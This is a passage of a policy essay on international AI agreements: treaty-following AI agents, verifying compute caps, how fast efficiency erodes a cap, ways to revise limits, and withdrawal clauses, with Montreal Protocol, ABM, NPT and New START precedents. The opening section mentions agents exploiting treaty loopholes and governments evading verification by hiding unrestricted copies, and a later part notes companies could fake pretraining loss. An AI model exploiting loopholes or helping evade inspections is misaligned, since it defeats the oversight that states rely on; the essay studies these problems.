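*Treaty-Following AI* suggests building compliance into the AI systems that states use. A treaty-following agent would carry out its government's orders except those that would breach a particular treaty. For example, a military agent might plan a cyberattack on an enemy's air defences but refuse to attack a hospital's computers if the treaty protected them. If other states could confirm that a government was using such agents, they might not need to monitor every order it gave.

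The proposal covers only agents that states deploy, so it would not control private companies. It also raises legal questions, such as who is responsible if an agent misreads the treaty and whether a special tribunal should settle disputes over the treaty's meaning. An agent might exploit loopholes that a human official would be ashamed to use. A government could also deceive an honest agent, for example by telling it that a hospital was a military headquarters.

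Other states would also need to know which agent the government was using. The government could show inspectors the obedient version and run a copy without the restrictions in a secret facility. Treaty-following AI therefore depends on much of the verification it is meant to make less intrusive. Scher and Thiergart think that a few years of research could probably make current AI systems refuse to violate agreements, but that this may be extremely difficult for more capable ones. Treaty-following AI would be most useful for research bans, because if AI systems did most research and refused to help with banned work, human scientists would struggle to keep up without them.

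### What could bind now

Drafters don't have to accept or reject each duty whole, because some parts are easier to check than others.

| Duty | What could bind now | What should wait |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents | Prompt notice of defined incidents that cause serious harm outside the developer | Reports of near misses inside laboratories, until regulators can see the logs |
| Test before release | Filing the test results and the model's fingerprint before release | Foreign tests of unreleased models, until secure facilities exist |
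| Stay under a training limit | Registering chips and large data centres, and letting inspectors count them | An exact limit for working data centres, until traffic recorders and a neutral data centre have survived hostile testing |
| Avoid a line of research | Protection for whistleblowers | The ban itself, which needs a clear definition as well as better tools |

People who think superintelligence is close will find this too slow. Scher and colleagues make verification central to their draft agreement because the parties don't trust each other, and would accept intrusive inspections rather than wait for less intrusive technology. States could enforce a crude training limit today by switching off every large data centre they couldn't check, but that would shut down services that businesses and hospitals use. Governments would probably do this only in a crisis, and even then hidden sites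 could exceed a low limit.

Governments will be able to verify a training limit sooner if they start testing the equipment for checking it before they agree on what the limit should be. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments could begin with a binding agreement that each will open one civilian data centre to a joint trial. Neither would have to limit its AI development, and each could see whether the other let the inspectors in.

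## How duties can be revised and how states leave

Even if the United States and China could verify a training limit, they would still have to agree on how to change it. A precise limit can be out of date within a year or two, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computation. But a limit that members can easily loosen or abandon would not reassure the others. For example, a Chinese leader who halted a national project in return for an American promise would want that promise to outlast the next US election.

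### How quickly a compute limit ages

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, after two years every company could obey the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in MIRI's draft and still build models that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start, 36 times the cap (6 × 6 = 36).

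To get this figure, Ho and colleagues used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then compared models of different sizes within three families of Meta's Llama models, where the training recipe stayed the same. Ability rose by 0.168 points on average each time training compute grew 2.7-fold. Frontier models also improved by 0.297 points a year beyond the gains from extra compute. Matching that yearly gain through compute alone would take about six times as much compute.

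The result depends heavily on the choice of Llama family. One family implies a fourfold gain each year and another a twentyfold gain, and the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Scher and Thiergart rely on an older estimate of threefold, and add that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation as the year before.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Worth of 10²⁴ FLOP after one year | After two years | After three years |
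|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ |
| 3× | 3 × 10²⁴ | 9 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 6× | 6 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 50× | 5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 1.3 × 10²⁹ |

The table assumes that efficiency improves at a constant rate and by the same factor at every scale. The second assumption is doubtful. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large training runs far more than small ones. A low cap may therefore lose its effect more slowly than a high one. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design 3.7 times. If those gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a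 year. But their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's cap.

The treaty itself might make the first assumption fail, since both the cap and any limits on research would slow the search for better methods. But if Patel and Han are right about data, a ban on algorithm research would miss much of the problem, because companies could keep collecting and filtering better text.

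A cap on training compute has to be lowered as training becomes more efficient, or it becomes less strict. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 2.8 × 10²² after two years. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored, could perform that many operations in about three weeks. Inspectors would therefore have to track smaller and smaller clusters, which is why Scher and Thiergart say that monitoring must either expand over time or cover a lot of computing power from the start.

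### Frontier models under the threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Kaplan thinks a company could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding that figure in a single training run.

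California and New York both set the compute threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵. A treaty that copied the state laws would not cover most of Anthropic's models from this year.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026) called the disclosure bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" doesn't rule out the strongest models having used more, and that what matters is how much computation the dangerous capabilities need. I think Nesov is right, and the news is much worse for a cap of 10²⁶ or 10²⁷ than for MIRI's cap, which is at least a hundred times lower.

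Kaplan also called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because companies need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning (training by reward). This is a reason to limit the total compute a company uses to improve AI, as Dean and Larsen propose, rather than the size of each training run.

### Ways to keep a duty current

Drafters can choose among several ways of updating a limit, which differ mainly in who must consent to a change and how far ahead states can know their duties.

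| Method | Whose consent a change needs | What states can count on |
|---|---|---|
| Annex amended by vote | A majority | The current limit, until the next vote |
| Review conference | Usually everyone | The text, even after it is out of date |
| Expiry date | Everyone who would have to renew | The limit, until a known day |
| Capability trigger | Nobody, once states agree on the test | The aim, but not which models it will catch |
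| Expert body | The experts, whom states authorise in advance | The procedure, but not the limit |

The Montreal Protocol lets its parties vote on tighter limits for a listed chemical if they can't reach consensus. A two-thirds majority can bind every party, including those that voted against, as long as it includes most developing countries and most industrialised ones. So far the parties have always managed without a vote, but a country that wants to hold out knows that the others could outvote it. In an AI treaty, the United States and China would each insist that no majority counts without them, and either could then block a change by holding out.

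Some treaties let outvoted states opt out. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling. Norway lodged an objection, so the halt does not bind it, and Norwegian ships still hunt whales. Opt-outs respect states' consent, but the state most likely to opt out of a stricter AI limit is the one with the most advanced models.

Even an annex can be slow to change. After the Salisbury poisoning in March 2018, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took 27 months to add Novichok agents to its lists and bring the change into force. If an AI cap took as long to change, efficiency growing sixfold a year would rise about 56-fold in the meantime. Review conferences are slower. Parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold one every five years, in which time the same growth would compound to nearly 8,000-fold, and the 2015 and 2022 conferences ended without an agreed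 document.

A timetable in the treaty could make much of this adjustment without a vote. For example, the cap could fall by two-thirds each year unless members decided otherwise. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, the cap would in effect be four times looser after two years, instead of 36 times looser if it stayed fixed. Governments would know years ahead what they had agreed to, much as they did with the dates for ending CFCs. But within a few years the cap would start to restrict ordinary scientific computing, so members would still have to meet and set a floor.

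A capability trigger avoids ageing by measuring what a model can do. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. No company would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

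Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but objected that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. For example, 机器之心 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a worse score on an index of general ability (137 against 149). A limit set between those two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Companies could also make their loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for a better loss. Kaplan would add tests of finished models and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Those are harder to fake, but a government would learn that a model had exceeded the limit only after someone had built it.

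The last method, letting experts set the limit, is the fastest but requires the most trust, since a government accepts duties it hasn't seen. International drug control uses a compromise in which the World Health Organization recommends how strictly to control a drug and a UN commission of governments votes on the recommendation. In December 2020, after almost two years of delay, the commission voted 27 to 25 to accept the WHO's advice to move cannabis out of the strictest category. A process in which experts can only recommend may therefore be too slow for AI. MIRI's draft uses a different compromise, letting the head of its technical body change a limit for up to thirty days.

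### Deciding when limits should end

Governments also need a way to relax limits that have served their purpose. Finke looked for precedents in the main treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the ozone treaties and the Paris Agreement. None sets conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. They mostly provide for a state that wants to withdraw before then.

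Finke judges possible conditions for lifting the limits by four criteria: whether a condition tracks the real danger, even when companies or rivals try to manipulate it; whether states can verify that it has been met; whether it leaves them enough sovereignty; and whether it has worked in earlier treaties. Finke puts accuracy first and sovereignty second. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has plenty of precedent, but it does not depend on whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is the most accurate condition but has almost no precedent. A period without serious accidents is easier to check, but it is weak evidence about future models, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could stage an accident.

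The resulting proposal is for a compute limit among NATO members and China:

- The agreement runs for five years.
- A new organisation, set up at the start, proposes the conditions for relaxing the limit. They must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society.
- If governments can't agree on the conditions by the end of the term, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it.
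- A member may leave earlier because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

This resembles the path from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol, except that the restrictions apply from the first day and only the terms for lifting them come later. The weak point is that extending the agreement takes consent, so if talks fail, a government that wants the limits gone can refuse and wait for them to expire. MIRI's draft instead favors a government that wants the limits to stay, because permanently relaxing the cap takes consent. In both cases, the side that prefers what happens without a deal has little reason to bargain.

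### Whether to let members leave

Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may leave a treaty that has no withdrawal provision only if all the other members consent, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state can also appeal to a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Finke suggests that an outsider with a realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify, but this would be hard to argue because anyone drafting an AI treaty today would foresee that possibility.

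*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) gives two reasons to expect a withdrawal clause to attract members. The clause lets a state leave if circumstances or the other members' behaviour change, and a long notice period protects it from their sudden departure. A government with no lawful way out may cheat instead, which gives the others no warning.

The opposite worry is that an agreement barely binds a state that is free to leave it. Leaving does have consequences. Helfer notes in *Exiting Custom* that a state remains responsible for breaches it committed before it left. Averell Schmidt, who studied all the treaties registered with the UN, found that after a state withdrew from a treaty, its fellow members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with it over the next seven years. A government that expected to win the AI race would probably accept these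 consequences.

### Three endings

The ABM Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". In December 2001, President George W. Bush gave notice, saying that the treaty kept the United States from defending itself against terrorists and "rogue" states. Russia responded to the American exit by abandoning START II, a nuclear treaty that had never taken effect. The two governments had, however, just signed another nuclear treaty.

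The ABM Treaty lasted thirty years despite its exit clause, which may have made the treaty easier to accept in 1972. It ended when one side had become much stronger and thought the forbidden technology might work. The same conditions could arise within months of signing an AI agreement.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal, but this was of little use to North Korea's neighbours because North Korea had already produced plutonium as a member. It gave notice in March 1993, suspended its withdrawal a day before the period ran out, and in January 2003 claimed that only one day remained. Finke notes that many members still don't recognise the withdrawal. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

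No other country has left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its withdrawal clause didn't cause the treaty to collapse. Exits from other treaties have spread, though. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave the landmine ban, citing the threat from Russia.

Neither the United States nor Russia used the withdrawal clause in New START, the last treaty limiting their nuclear weapons. The treaty ran for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five years. The two governments agreed to extend it in 2021, two days before it would have lapsed. Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 but promised to respect its main limits. It also stopped sharing data on its stockpile, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, so this promise was hard to check. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American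 report that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number" during parts of 2024.

In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea, but in January he told an interviewer that "if it expires, it expires", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and the United States had not replied to the offer (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Trump said he wanted a better treaty, but talks had not begun nearly eight months after the expiry (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

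These cases don't show that an exit clause persuaded any state to join, because we can't know which states would have joined the same treaty without one. They do suggest that an expiry date damages a treaty's credibility more than an exit clause does. Bush had to announce a decision, give a reason and wait six months to leave the ABM Treaty, while Trump could end New START by doing nothing. That counts against Finke's five-year term and in favour of an agreement that continues unless a member acts to leave.

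Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could catch up, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. But that treaty had an exit. It bound its members for about fourteen years, and any of them could end it after that by giving two years' notice, without a reason. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the other navies had until the end of 1936 to prepare. The treaty is better evidence for a first term that no state can leave, followed by a long notice period, than for having no exit.

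Four months' notice is short by comparison; roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study required longer. Finke chose four months because the fastest builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time, so a member could still respond if an outsider started building one. But it gives the remaining members very little time, especially if the departing state already owns the chips and doesn't need to build a data centre. Drafters could allow four months when inspectors or a majority of members confirm that an outsider is advancing rapidly, and require a year or more otherwise. Inspectors would need access until the last day of the notice period, or the departing state could start its forbidden training run right after giving notice.
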